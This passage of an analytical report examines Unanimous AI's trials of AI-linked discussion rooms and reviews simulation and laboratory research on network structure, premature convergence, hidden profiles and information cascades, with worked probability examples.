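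The discussion was more lopsided than the division of opinion. Participants gave 410 reasons for or against the candidates, and 260 (63%) concerned DeSantis. Chris Christie attracted nine reasons and Tim Scott two. The researchers present this as a sign that DeSantis was the candidate people thought of first and that he held up under criticism. It could equally mean that the agents kept bringing each room back to the candidate the other rooms were discussing. Fifteen unlinked rooms would have shown whether people had more to say about Scott when no agents were relaying other rooms' comments about DeSantis.

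The Raven's study offers a clearer case of a group changing its mind. On one puzzle, a wrong answer had the most support for the first minute. The right answer took the lead after 62 seconds, lost ground as people argued, and pulled ahead for good after 106 seconds. Rosenberg and colleagues chose this example to show that linked rooms can correct an early mistake, and it does. But the groups also got about a fifth of the puzzles wrong, and any premature convergence would show up there. In some of those puzzles, one room may have found the right answer but failed to persuade the others before time ran out.

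For another puzzle, the researchers charted when people in each room first argued for the right answer themselves and when an agent brought it to a room that had not thought of it. The company could make the same chart for the puzzles that the groups got wrong, to see whether the right answer had come up and then been dropped. Charts of the wrong answers would show whether the agents had spread those instead.

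The basketball study also collected the data needed to measure convergence. Participants made private forecasts before each discussion, and the software tracked each person's view throughout. The researchers could have compared the spread of opinion before and after, but they report only accuracy. *New Study*, Unanimous AI's announcement of the results, presents quick agreement as a selling point and says that every group of 25 "easily converged on a forecast" within five minutes. But a forecast did not require much agreement. A group whose support split 55% to 45% between the two teams, all at the lower stake, would count as having made one.

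### Who ran the trials

Unanimous AI staff co-wrote the papers on all nine trials. Several papers also have authors from Carnegie Mellon, including Anita Woolley, a researcher on collective intelligence who co-wrote the brainstorming study. No team without ties to the company appears to have published a trial of linked rooms or repeated one of these.

This doesn't mean the results are wrong. The researchers report their weaker figures along with their stronger ones, so the baseball and basketball results can be recalculated, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the basketball study had a limited sample. Their comparisons are also reasonable for a company selling a product. An organization that wants to hear from 75 employees is probably choosing between a survey and a big meeting, and will want to know whether linked rooms do better than those.

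All the trials with a comparison group also favoured linked rooms, across puzzles, estimates, sports and brainstorming. These results are probably not all luck. Most likely, people in linked rooms do better than people answering alone and enjoy the discussion more than they would a crowded chat. The authors go further and attribute the gains to the exchange of arguments across the whole group. In the basketball paper, they argue that groups did better when discussion was livelier, which they take as a sign that debate matters and that adding up opinions would not be enough. But people could debate just as energetically in an unlinked room, so this finding does not show that exchange across the whole group produced the gains.

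### What an unlinked comparison would need

In the basic design, researchers would randomly assign groups to linked or unlinked rooms, with the same room size, time limit and questions, and combine the rooms' answers with the same formula. If linked and unlinked rooms did equally well, the benefit would come from small-group discussion. If unlinked rooms did better on rugged problems, that would support the worry from Lazer and Friedman's simulations that fast sharing ends the search too soon.

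An unlinked comparison would have to switch off the relays and also limit the live support graph to each person's own room. If the graph showed the whole group's support, people in supposedly separate rooms could still see what the others thought.

A third set of rooms, in which an agent challenges people but carries nothing in from outside, would also help. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that this comparison matters. In that experiment, 414 people in groups of three chose the best candidate for a job. Each person held some information that the others lacked, so a group could easily settle on the wrong candidate by discussing only what everyone already knew. Some groups had help from a language model that summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued against the group's favourite, but was not told which candidate was best. With its help, 56.5%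 of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it.

No information came in from other groups, so the improvement came from changing how three people talked to one another. Linking agents also summarize and challenge, so some of the benefit of linked rooms might come from disagreement, which an agent could provide without any links. The experiment also shows that randomizing well over a hundred groups is practical when the groups are small.

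Unanimous AI already runs similar comparisons for its other agents. When Schumann and colleagues tested contributor agents on baseball forecasts, teams of four or five had the agents' help in half the trials. That study and the company's fantasy baseball and World Cup trials all concern contributor agents, so they don't test the effect of linking rooms. But the researchers could switch links on and off in the same way.

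Whether such a trial could give an answer would depend largely on the task. If unlinked rooms predicted 57% of basketball games correctly, halfway between the 52% of individuals and the 62% of linked groups, researchers would need about 1,500 games for each kind of room to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between linked and unlinked rooms. That is more than the NBA's whole regular season. Raven's puzzles would allow a much smaller trial. If unlinked rooms scored 72%, halfway between the simulated votes and the linked groups, about a dozen groups of 35 in each condition should be enough, or about 840 people in all. This estimate is rough because it treats each answer as independent.

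But each Raven's puzzle has one right answer, so a group that reaches it quickly loses nothing by agreeing. To find out whether links reduce the variety of ideas, researchers would need an open-ended task, such as the traffic cone one, and enough time for rooms to develop different ideas. They would count the distinct ideas both in each room and across all the rooms, since links could plausibly increase the number in each room while reducing the total.

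## Simulations of groups searching for solutions

Researchers have compared linked and unlinked groups many times in computer simulations, where agents following simple rules stand in for people. A small calculation shows the problem they study. Suppose 15 rooms face a question with an obvious solution, which every room finds, and a better one, which each room has a 10% chance of finding. If all 15 rooms search to the end, the chance that at least one of them finds the better solution is

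1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 0.79

Now suppose three rooms finish first, the linking agents relay their answer, and the other 12 rooms adopt it and stop looking. Only three rooms have really searched, so the chance falls to

1 − 0.9³ = 0.27

Without any links, though, a discovery stays in its room. On average, 1.5 of the 15 rooms would know the better solution, and that solution would win a majority vote among the rooms about once in 30,000 tries. The group does best if the rooms search separately and then compare answers.

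How much an early relay hurts depends on how people react to it. If half of the 12 rooms hear the early answer and keep looking anyway, nine rooms search in all, and the chance of finding the better solution is 61%. The calculation also assumes that people recognize the better solution as soon as they hear it. Agents in most of the simulations can do this, but people often can't.

### Fast learners and slow learners

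Most of this research goes back to a 1991 model by James March, a scholar of organizations, which Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006) summarize and extend in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*. March imagined a company whose employees hold beliefs about a long list of facts, and which also has a set of official beliefs, called the "code". The code is updated to reflect the beliefs of employees who are right about more facts than it is, and the employees gradually learn from the code.

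When employees learned quickly, the company's knowledge improved fast and then stopped improving, because everyone soon believed the same things. Slower learning left the company with better knowledge in the long run. An employee's correct belief can fix an error in the code only while the employee still holds it, and fast learners drop such beliefs before the code incorporates them.

Lazer and Friedman's full study, published in 2007, simulated agents that learn directly from one another through a network. The agents search an NK landscape, an artificial problem whose difficulty the researcher can adjust. A solution is a string of N digits, each 0 or 1. Each digit contributes to the solution's score, and K is the number of other digits that affect its contribution. The computer draws the contributions at random, and the score is their average. When K is 0, the digits don't affect one another's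 contributions, so improving one digit at a time always leads to the best solution. When K is larger, a change that improves one digit's contribution may lower those of several others.

The traffic cones show how this can trap a searcher. Suppose a cone on the floor makes a passable doorstop, worth 0.5. Hanging it from the ceiling makes it worth 0.2, and putting a bulb in it on the floor makes it worth 0.4, but doing both makes a lamp worth 0.9. Someone who tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will never get from the doorstop to the lamp, because either change alone makes things worse.

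Lazer and Friedman also rescaled the scores so that good solutions would stand out. They divided each score by the best possible score and raised the result to the eighth power. A solution 90% as good as the best then scores 0.43, and one 70% as good scores 0.06.

In each round, an agent looks at its contacts' solutions and copies the best one if it beats the agent's own. Otherwise the agent changes a single digit and keeps the change if the score goes up. According to *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016), which later reproduced the result, the main comparison is between a fully connected network, in which everyone sees everyone, and a lattice, in which agents see only their nearest neighbours. The lattice resembles the ring of rooms in Unanimous AI's patent, and the fully connected network resembles the current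 system.

The fully connected network does better early because a good solution reaches everyone at once, and it does worse later for the same reason. If 100 agents with 15-digit solutions all copy the best one in the first round, they have at most 15 different single-digit changes to try between them. They improve that solution until no single-digit change helps, even if a better solution exists elsewhere. In a lattice, the same good solution spreads one neighbourhood at a time. Distant agents keep improving other solutions in the meantime, and when two solutions meet, agents adopt the better one.

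Lazer and Friedman found that faster communication had the same effect as a more efficient network. A system that links discussion rooms could therefore slow convergence by relaying between them less often, while still connecting every room to every other.

### Groups that are nearly separate

The simulation by Fang and colleagues is the closest to linked rooms. They replaced March's code with direct contact between employees, whom they sorted into groups of seven. Each employee had six contacts, at first almost all in the same group. The researchers then redirected a share of these links to random people in other groups. The groups were nearly isolated when no links were redirected and disappeared when all were.

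Each employee holds 100 beliefs, each right, wrong or blank. In every period, for each belief, employees have a 30% chance of adopting the majority view among the contacts who score higher than they do. To make the problem rugged, the researchers scored beliefs in blocks of five. A block earns five points if all five beliefs are right and nothing if any is wrong, so the highest possible score is 100.

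The company learned most in the long run when about 10% of the links crossed between groups, though a broad range of small shares gave good results. Above 10%, more crossing links made learning faster but the final result worse. When most links crossed between groups, employees quickly stopped disagreeing about facts. When everyone had a link to everyone else, the final score was only about 36.7.

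Fully isolated groups scored close to zero, which looks like a strong argument for linking. But much of this comes from a rule of the model. These employees never think of anything themselves: they can only copy someone who is doing better, and if nobody is, they keep the beliefs they have. At the start, each belief has a one-in-three chance of being right, so the chance that a given block of five is right is (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243. A group of seven people has 140 blocks between them, and the chance that all 140 are wrong is

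(1 − 1/243)¹⁴⁰ = 0.56

So in more than half of the isolated groups, everyone starts with a score of zero, nobody has anyone to copy, and the group never learns anything. But five people discussing a traffic cone can come up with an idea that none of them had at the start. The model therefore exaggerates how much isolation hurts real groups. This objection applies less to its finding that too many links hurt, although agents who never have new ideas also can't recover from agreeing too early.

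It is unclear where linked rooms fall on this scale. Any room can reach any other, which suggests the fully connected end, but a person in a linked room hears mostly from the other four people in it. If people in a room type ten messages a minute and their agent adds one or two from outside, then 9% to 17% of the messages come from other rooms, close to the share that worked best in the simulation. However, one relayed message may sum up what a whole room thinks, which a single link between two employees cannot do. To determine how isolated the rooms are, researchers would have to measure how often people change their minds because of a relay, rather than just count links or messages.

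### When separate groups should compare notes

Fang and colleagues compare their result with the geneticist Sewall Wright's theory of how a species escapes from a merely adequate design. When all members of a species are alike, breeding produces more of the same, and most mutations do harm. Wright thought species escaped because they consist of many small local populations, isolated enough to develop differently but not completely cut off.

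Computer scientists use a similar arrangement in evolutionary algorithms, which look for a solution by copying existing candidates with random changes and keeping the better ones. In an island model, several populations of candidates evolve separately, and each island periodically sends copies of its best candidate to its neighbours. This copying is called migration, and it does much the same job as a relay between rooms. The time between migrations is called the migration interval.

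In *Design and analysis of migration in parallel evolutionary algorithms*, Lässig and Sudholt (2013) proved that occasional migration can succeed where both constant mixing and complete separation fail. They designed a problem made of a series of blocks. In each block, a candidate can develop in one of two directions that look equally good at first. One direction stops yielding improvements partway through the block, and only the other leads to the next block.

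The problem works like a maze in which one of the two passages at every fork is a dead end. Suppose there are ten forks. A single crowd that always moves together has a 50% chance of choosing correctly at each fork, so it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through the maze. If 15 groups go in separately and never communicate, the chance that at least one gets through is still only about 1.5%. But if the groups split up at each fork, and those who reach the dead end then join those who chose correctly, they fail only if all 15 choose wrongly at the same fork. Their chance of getting through the maze is about 99.97%.

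The outcome depends on when the groups compare notes. If they do so too soon, both passages still look equally good, and everyone may follow a group heading for the dead end. Lässig and Sudholt proved that an island model with very frequent migration behaves like a single mixed population, while very rare migration leaves many islands stuck. In both cases the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so even moderately large problems become impractical to solve. With a suitable interval between migrations, the time grows far more slowly.

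Islands also need time after a migration to become different again. Migrants bring parts of their solution that have not mattered yet, so the receiving islands start the next block with the same tendencies. Lässig and Sudholt showed that random changes remove this similarity only if the islands are left alone long enough. Similarly, a room in a linked session would need time without relays before its ideas become independent again, and a relay every 30 to 60 seconds may not leave enough.

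The proof doesn't favour sparse networks, however. Its main version requires any small set of islands to have more than twice as many neighbours as members, because about half of the islands that receive a good solution will go wrong in the next block. Unless each successful island reaches more than two others, the good solution may die out. A ring doesn't meet this requirement, although the researchers adapt the result to cover rings too. Having many links is therefore an advantage when the timing is right, which gives some support to Unanimous AI's move from a ring to full connection.

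Lässig and Sudholt built this problem to make the difference as large as possible, so the proof shows what can happen, not what usually does. But in *Analysis of Speedups in Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms for Combinatorial Optimization*, Lässig and Sudholt (2011) found that the frequency of migration could also determine whether the speedup was enormous or small on more ordinary tasks, such as sorting a list and finding the shortest route.

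Designers don't have to fix the migration interval in advance. In *Design and Analysis of Schemes for Adapting Migration Intervals*, Mambrini and Sudholt (2015) propose that islands migrate less and less often while no island is improving, and more often once one finds an improvement, to reduce communication while still spreading improvements quickly. Linked discussion groups could also communicate less often while none is making progress. But communicating more often after an improvement could backfire on a rugged problem, because the first improvement found may lead to a local optimum.

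### What agents copy

In Lazer and Friedman's simulation, agents copy whoever is doing best. Barkoczi and Galesic tested whether the advantage of slow networks depends on that rule. For 200 rounds, their 100 agents searched NK landscapes with 15 digits and K set to 0 or 7. Some groups used the same rule, and others used a conformity rule, copying the most common solution among the contacts they looked at. Under both rules, an agent looked at three or nine contacts and switched only if the other solution scored higher than its own. The researchers ran every combination 1,000 times.

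On the simple landscape, every group eventually found the best solution, and the groups that followed the best member found it first. On the rugged landscape, groups whose members conformed with a sample of three did best in the long run. Groups that followed the best member led early but soon settled on a single mediocre solution. The researchers then tried ten networks, including the eight that Mason and Watts used in their experiment with people. Efficient networks did worse than inefficient ones when agents followed the best member, but better when agents conformed.

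Conformity protects variety because an agent whose three contacts all have different solutions has no most common one to copy, so it goes back to searching alone. At the start, with 32,768 possible solutions handed out at random, the chance that any two of the three contacts agree is about 1 in 11,000, so almost every agent searches alone. Agreement becomes common only after many agents have improved their solutions and arrived at the same ones, and by then there are good solutions to copy. An efficient network helps at that stage because it spreads a rare good solution to everyone.

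Small samples helped under both rules on the rugged landscape. An agent that looks at only three contacts is more likely to miss the current favourite and keep searching. Linked rooms work similarly when the matching engine sends them one idea at a time. By contrast, the patent's summary of all the rooms is the largest possible sample, as is the live support graph once it covers the whole group.

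Barkoczi and Galesic use their result to explain why Mason and Watts found that efficient networks did better. Participants in that experiment were much more likely to copy a solution shared by two or three of their contacts than one that only one contact had. If people tend to copy what is common, full connection is less of a risk for linked rooms than Lazer and Friedman's model suggests. But the conformists in the simulation always checked that the common solution was better before adopting it. People who follow the majority without being able to check might spread a mistake.

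Each of these groups used a single rule, but real groups are mixed. Pykälä, Dillion and Galesic (2026), in *Heterogeneous learning strategies interact with social network structure and problem complexity*, simulated competition between groups, with the more successful ones reproducing. Copying the best and copying the most common could coexist in the same group. The best mixture depended on the size and density of the network and the complexity of the task.

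All of these agents either copy or work alone. In the model in *Copy or collaborate?*, agents can also work out new solutions together. Groups that only copied their better members often did worse than the same number of agents working independently, but groups could keep the benefits of an efficient network by collaborating first and copying later. The company could apply this to linked rooms by using early relays to give people material to build on and later ones to show which answers have the most support. What the matching engine sends at the start would then matter as much as when it starts sending.

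### When evidence is scarce

The models so far assume that an agent can see how good a solution is. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, a paper in the philosophy of science, drops that assumption and models researchers who must learn from unreliable experiments. It begins with four doctors choosing between an old treatment and a new one. The new treatment is better, but none of them knows this. They put the chance that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, and each uses the treatment that seems more promising, so only the last two try the new one.

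Both of them happen to get slightly disappointing results, which have a 60% chance of occurring if the new treatment is worse and a 40% chance if it is better. Since the new treatment is in fact better, the chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. When the four doctors share their results, even the most optimistic doctor's estimate drops from 66% to 46%. Everybody goes back to the old treatment, and since using it reveals nothing about the new one, nobody discovers the mistake. If the most optimistic doctor had seen only one of the two results, the estimate would have dropped to about 56%, and the doctor would have run another trial.

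Zollman then simulated larger groups, 10,000 times each. Doctors arranged in a circle, who shared results only with their two neighbours, found the better treatment more often than doctors who all shared with one another, but they took much longer. To check whether this held for other networks, Zollman tried every possible network of three to six doctors. The share of possible links that a network contained was the best predictor of how often a group failed to find the better treatment. In well-connected groups, one run of bad luck led several doctors to give up on the better treatment at once.

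This trap could occur in linked rooms. New arguments for an option come mainly from the people still discussing it, so if every room drops an option early, the groups may never reconsider it. The matching engine could bring it back only if someone had argued for it before the rooms dropped it.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the benefit of sparse networks often disappears. In Zollman's original, the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Each researcher tries one of them 1,000 times per round, so the new treatment averages 501 successes and the old one 500, a difference that chance can easily hide. With ten researchers, the circle's advantage shrinks to less than two percentage points when the new treatment works 51% of the time, and disappears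 at 52.5%.

The circle's advantage over the fully connected group also shrinks as groups get larger. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the circle chose correctly in 100% of runs and the fully connected group in 99.12%. But the circle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group, and few organizations would accept that delay to remove an error rate of less than 1%.

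Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse networks help only when learning is hard, meaning that the options are nearly equal, the group is small and each round brings little evidence. They also find it strange to respond to a shortage of evidence by sharing less of it. Stubborn researchers who keep testing an unpopular option would have the same benefit and still let everyone see all the data. They cite a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which agents sometimes try the option they think is worse. The circle did better when agents seldom did this, and the fully connected group did better when they did it often. They also cite a model by Holman and Bruner in which some agents only try to win others over to their own view, and well-connected groups resist them better.

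Linked rooms seem to belong in the hard category. Five to 15 rooms make a small network, and a few minutes of talk about a new product yields little firm evidence. The rooms also lack the steady supply of new data that lets large groups recover from mistakes in these simulations. Doctors can run another trial, but people in a chat room have only what they already know. Once they have said it, more rounds won't correct a mistake.

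### How closely linked rooms match the models

The long-run results may not apply to discussions with a deadline, because a fully connected network falls behind only after it runs out of improvements. The simulations run for hundreds of rounds, while a five-minute forecast with relays every 30 seconds has about ten, so a short session might end while the fully connected network is still ahead, even on a rugged problem. But simulated agents change one digit per round, while a room can propose and abandon an idea between two relays. Rooms may therefore reach the long run much sooner than simulated agents do, especially if they stop searching as soon as they hear a popular answer.

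Most of these models also measure success by the average solution across all the agents, which penalizes unlinked groups for any discovery that doesn't spread. A company looking for one product, by contrast, needs only one good idea and somebody who notices it. If organizers collected an answer from each of 15 unlinked rooms and had experts compare them, they could get the full 79% from the opening example without relays during the discussion. However, they would need people who can judge the answers, and everyone else would have no chance to improve on them.

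The largest difference is that agents in the copying models know the score of every solution they look at, while people in linked rooms hear only an answer, a reason and some indication of how confident the other room was. Copying in the models can trap a group at a local optimum, but it never makes anyone's solution worse at the time, because agents adopt only better ones. In a room, a persuasive argument can lead people to replace a good answer with a bad one. Fast links could therefore be more harmful than the models suggest. They could also be less harmful, because people who can't see scores have less reason to copy at once and more reason to argue.

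People also don't copy whole solutions. Someone who hears about a cone-shaped lamp from another room can borrow only the bulb, which the best-member rule in Lazer and Friedman's model does not allow. Borrowing parts is one way for a group to move past a mediocre solution that small changes can't improve, and it is the best argument for relaying ideas between groups early.

None of these models includes anything like the matching engine. Their agents see the solutions their contacts hold and follow either the best or the most common one. The engine instead chooses the idea that most challenges a room's current favourite, whether or not that idea is good or popular. A simulation could add this rule fairly easily by giving each room a favourite, having the engine send it the strongest opposing solution, and comparing the result with random relays and with no relays. Running it on both smooth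 and rugged landscapes would show whether challenges keep rooms searching or still lead them all to the same few answers.

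## Shared facts, herding and information cascades

People in a discussion judge an option from the facts they know and from what others seem to think of it, unlike the agents in the copying models. Psychologists and economists have studied how groups do this, mostly without AI, and their results give reasons both to link rooms and to worry about linking them.

### Facts that only one person knows

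Linking can help most when the evidence for the best option is scattered among many people. Stasser and Titus (1985) created this situation in an experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Students read about three imaginary candidates for student body president, then met in groups of four to choose the best one. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In 18 groups, every member read all of these points, and 83% of those groups chose A.

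In 38 other groups, each member read only part of the information. They learned all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, a different two for each person. What they read also made B, or both B and C, look better than they were. Together, the four members of each group knew all eight of A's good points and could have shared them, but only 18% of these groups chose A.

Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Discussion did not uncover it. In the groups where everyone's reading favoured B, the share of people who preferred B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards. Stasser and Titus attribute this to which facts get mentioned. More people can mention a fact that everyone knows, and people mostly mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four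 know comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows.

In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. They spent more time discussing facts that all three members knew, but only the amount they discussed the other facts affected the quality of their decisions.

Separate rooms cannot solve this problem when the facts are spread across them. Suppose 15 rooms are choosing between two products. Everybody knows four facts in favour of product B. Eight equally strong facts favour product A, but each is known to only one person, in a different room for each fact. A room working alone has at most one fact for A and four for B, so all 15 rooms choose B, and any extra rooms would too. If at least five of the eight facts reached every room, each would have more evidence for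 A than for B.

The chance of that depends heavily on how many facts come out. If each fact has a 30% chance that its owner mentions it and an agent relays it, at least five get through only 6% of the time. At 70%, they get through 81% of the time. The matching engine favors new material, which helps counter the habit of going over what everyone knows. But agents tend to drop points that nobody else in a room takes up, and a fact that only one person knows is very likely to be one of them. An agent might do more good by first asking quiet members what they know. The facilitator in the experiment with 414 people, which also used a hidden profile, encouraged quiet members.

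Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help bring out the facts about A. In 17 of the groups, half the members had read a description that favoured B and half one that favoured C. These groups chose A 12% of the time, compared with 24% when everyone's reading favoured B, but the difference could easily be chance. All seven groups that chose A in either condition had at least two members who preferred A from the start. So the matching engine's practice of challenging a room's favourite may not be enough on its own, because people in a room that favours B learn little about A from hearing the case for C.

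### How a cascade starts

Relays carry choices as well as facts, and choices can mislead even people who reason correctly. The economist Abhijit Banerjee gave a well-known example in 1992. A hundred people choose in turn between two restaurants. General opinion slightly favours restaurant A, but 99 of them have a private tip that B is better. The one person with a tip for A chooses first and picks A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A, which cancels out their own tip for B, so they follow general opinion and pick A too. The third person learns nothing from the second choice, because the second person would have picked A whatever their tip. The third person therefore faces the same decision as the second, as does everyone after them, and all 100 end up in restaurant A.

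This is an information cascade, a run of identical choices in which each person sets aside private evidence and follows those who chose earlier. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) worked out the same idea independently in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. People in their model follow earlier choices because those choices are good evidence, not because they value conformity itself. But someone who follows gives no new evidence to the next person.

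In 1997, Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested this in the laboratory. One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and another held two dark and one light. The experimenters secretly picked an urn, and six people took turns looking at one ball from it in private, then announcing which urn they thought it was. A correct guess earned $2. A ball's color indicated the right urn two times out of three. If the first two people named the same urn, the third person's best guess was that urn too, even if their own ball suggested the other. The early announcements were lopsided enough to make a cascade reasonable in 56 rounds, and one formed in 41.

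Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and also tried a version that rewarded people for matching others' answers. Substantial cascades formed in that version too. It may be closer to a real meeting, where people often have some reason to agree with their colleagues besides wanting to be right.

### Fifteen rooms announcing their choices

The odds in the urn experiment can show how much a cascade would harm a group of rooms' judgment. Suppose 15 rooms must each predict whether a new product will sell, and in fact it will. Each room's own evidence points to the right answer with probability 2/3. The rooms announce their choices in turn, without giving reasons, and a room that finds the evidence evenly balanced flips a coin.

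Room 1 announces whatever its own evidence suggests. Room 2 agrees if its evidence points the same way and flips a coin if it doesn't. The chance that both announce the wrong answer is

1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9

and the chance that both announce the right answer is

2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9

In the other 2/9 of cases the two rooms disagree, their announcements cancel out, and Rooms 3 and 4 start again from the beginning. Once both rooms in a pair agree, the next room follows them whatever its own evidence. Room 1's announcement reveals its evidence and Room 2's probably does, and together they outweigh one room's evidence to the contrary. Every later room faces the same sum. A cascade is almost certain to have formed by the fifteenth room, and the chance that it is wrong is

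(2/9) ÷ (2/9 + 5/9) = 2/7, or about 29%

One room working alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so the other 14 rooms add almost nothing. Hundreds more would not help, since nearly all of them would be copying. If the 15 rooms instead chose separately and then voted, the majority would be wrong about 9% of the time.

| How the 15 rooms decide | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One room decides alone | 33% |
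| Rooms announce in turn, and a torn room flips a coin | 29% |
| Rooms announce in turn, and a torn room trusts its own evidence | 20% |
| Seven rooms choose before hearing anything, then the rest announce in turn | about 16% |
| All rooms choose separately and vote | 9% |

The fourth row adapts a suggestion by Bikhchandani and colleagues that a group may do better if nobody sees the first few choices until all of them are in. Holding back relays at the start of a session would serve the same purpose, and here it nearly halves the chance of a mistake even though the other eight rooms still hear everything.

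They also show that a slightly better-informed leader can be bad for the group. If Room 1 were right 70% of the time and the other rooms two-thirds of the time, Room 2 and every later room would always defer to Room 1, and the group would be wrong 30% of the time. If Room 1 were slightly less reliable than the others, Room 2 would go by its own evidence, and later rooms could learn from the evidence of both. A group would therefore do best to hear from its best-informed members last, but experts tend to speak first.

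### Whether reasons break a cascade

Linked rooms differ from the model in several ways, most of them in the rooms' favour. The largest difference is that relays include reasons. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare people who see only earlier choices with people who see the evidence behind those choices. When the evidence is visible, people who follow the crowd still add their private evidence to the common pool, and enough contrary evidence will change the group's mind. If every room passed on its evidence, the fifteenth room would be as accurate as a vote of all 15, and wrong only 9% of the time.

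Even a little outside evidence can end a cascade, because a cascade rests on the evidence of one or two early choosers, no matter how many people have copied them since. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate what happens when 1,000 people choose in turn and each person's evidence is right 75% of the time. Without public evidence, the group settles on the right answer 81% of the time. One piece of public evidence, no more reliable than each person's own, raises this to 86% on average, and ten pieces raise it to 98%. The researchers also describe a New Mexico village where the share of farmers growing a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% by 1949 because the villagers decided the corn tasted worse.

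A relay can supply new evidence only if somebody voices it. Suppose a room leans toward "it will sell", hears that two other rooms think otherwise, and goes along with them. Its contrary evidence reaches other rooms only if someone still explains why they think it will sell. The hidden-profile experiments suggest that people often don't do this, since they mostly discuss facts that support the current favourite. The matching engine can make up for this in a room that hears a challenge, because the challenge gives doubters a chance to speak.

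Timing matters, as it did in the island models. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that weak public evidence can make some people worse off if it arrives before anyone has chosen. It may lead the first person to choose without using private evidence, so later people learn less from that choice. After a cascade has started, new evidence can only help. This is another reason to hold back relays between linked rooms at first and send challenges once the rooms have begun to agree.

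The live support graph shows running totals of people's choices without their reasons. In the model, these totals are as dangerous as a full list of who chose what, because all that matters is how many more people have chosen one option than the other. This is a good reason to widen the graph gradually, as Thinkscape does.

Sharing degrees of confidence should also help. A yes-or-no answer leaves out most of what a room knows, including how strongly it holds its view, which would help other rooms decide how much weight to give it. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof by Lee (1991) that when people can choose from a continuous range of options, their choices generally converge on the right one. Linked rooms come closer to this condition when relays include how sure a room was, or when questions call for a number rather than a yes or no. But Thinkscape may misjudge a room's confidence,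 and its relays would then pass the error on to other rooms.

In the cascade model, each person chooses once, while people in discussion rooms talk at the same time and can change their minds. That makes a strict cascade less likely, but a group can still treat one early opinion as many.

### Counting one argument several times

Suppose one basketball fan in Room 1 says that Minnesota's best scorer looked tired. Agents pass the comment to Rooms 2 and 3, where people repeat it in their own words. Agents from both rooms then tell Room 4 that Minnesota's star is struggling. Somebody in Room 4 might reasonably think that two groups had noticed this separately, when both were repeating one person's comment.

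The mistake can be large. Suppose the argument justifies doubling the odds against Minnesota. Someone who starts at 50% and hears it once should move to 67%. Someone who hears it three times and takes it for three independent observations would double the odds three times, to 8 to 1, and end up at 89%.

Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, tested whether people ignore the overlap in the information behind others' guesses. Participants took turns guessing a hidden fact, using private evidence and some of the earlier guesses. They saw few earlier guesses in sparse networks and many in dense ones. Seeing others' guesses improved accuracy in both, but twice as much in the sparse networks. People who allowed for the overlap should not do worse when they see more guesses, so the result is hard to explain unless participants ignored it. This is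 direct evidence from a human experiment that more connections can make a group learn less.

The matching engine sends only new insights, which should remove plain repeats, but it may not recognize the same observation when it returns in different words or attached to a different conclusion. The system's estimate of the group's view has a similar weakness. If ten people in ten rooms favour an answer because of one fan's remark, the formula counts ten supporters, the same as if each had a separate reason. An agent could reduce the problem by telling a room where an idea came from and how many rooms had reached it independently.

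*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) identifies when a group can reach the truth even though its members never correct for hearing the same information repeatedly. Each member starts with an independent, imperfect estimate and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the opinions they hear. As the group grows, its members' eventual opinions converge on the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks toward zero.

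That condition can fail easily. Suppose 14 rooms hear only from Room 1, while Room 1 hears from all of them, and each room gives equal weight to its own opinion and every opinion it hears. When the rooms reach agreement, Room 1's original view has 35% of the weight and each of the others has less than 5%. With 1,000 rooms, Room 1 would still have 33%, so its mistakes would never average out. In a fully connected group of 15, each room would have about 7%.

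Full connection therefore looks safe on this account, which favours the design. Golub and Jackson also found that how fast a group agrees is unrelated to whether it agrees on the truth, so quick agreement isn't a bad sign in itself. But if the engine sends one room's argument to all the others because that argument is the most persuasive, that room holds the central position while its argument spreads.

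Some rooms may also start with no opinion. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, a 2016 draft paper, extends the same averaging model to this case. Each starting view's final weight is roughly the share of rooms it reaches before any other view does, adjusted for how many connections those rooms have. In a two-way ring of 15 rooms where only Rooms 1, 2 and 3 begin with an idea, Room 2's idea reaches no other room first, because both its neighbours already have ideas. It ends up with about 7% of the weight, and the other two ideas get about 47% each. If every room were connected to every other, position would no longer matter, but the weights would depend on timing if one idea got to the undecided rooms a minute before the others.

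### What influence does to a crowd's estimate

Experiments on the "wisdom of crowds" quantify these effects. When many people guess a quantity, the average is often closer to the truth than most of the guesses, because high guesses offset low ones. Researchers disagree about whether this still holds when people can see one another's guesses.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's guesses, or nothing. They were paid for accuracy but not for agreeing. Seeing other people's answers sharply reduced the variety of guesses and made students more confident, but it did not significantly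 improve the group's collective answer.

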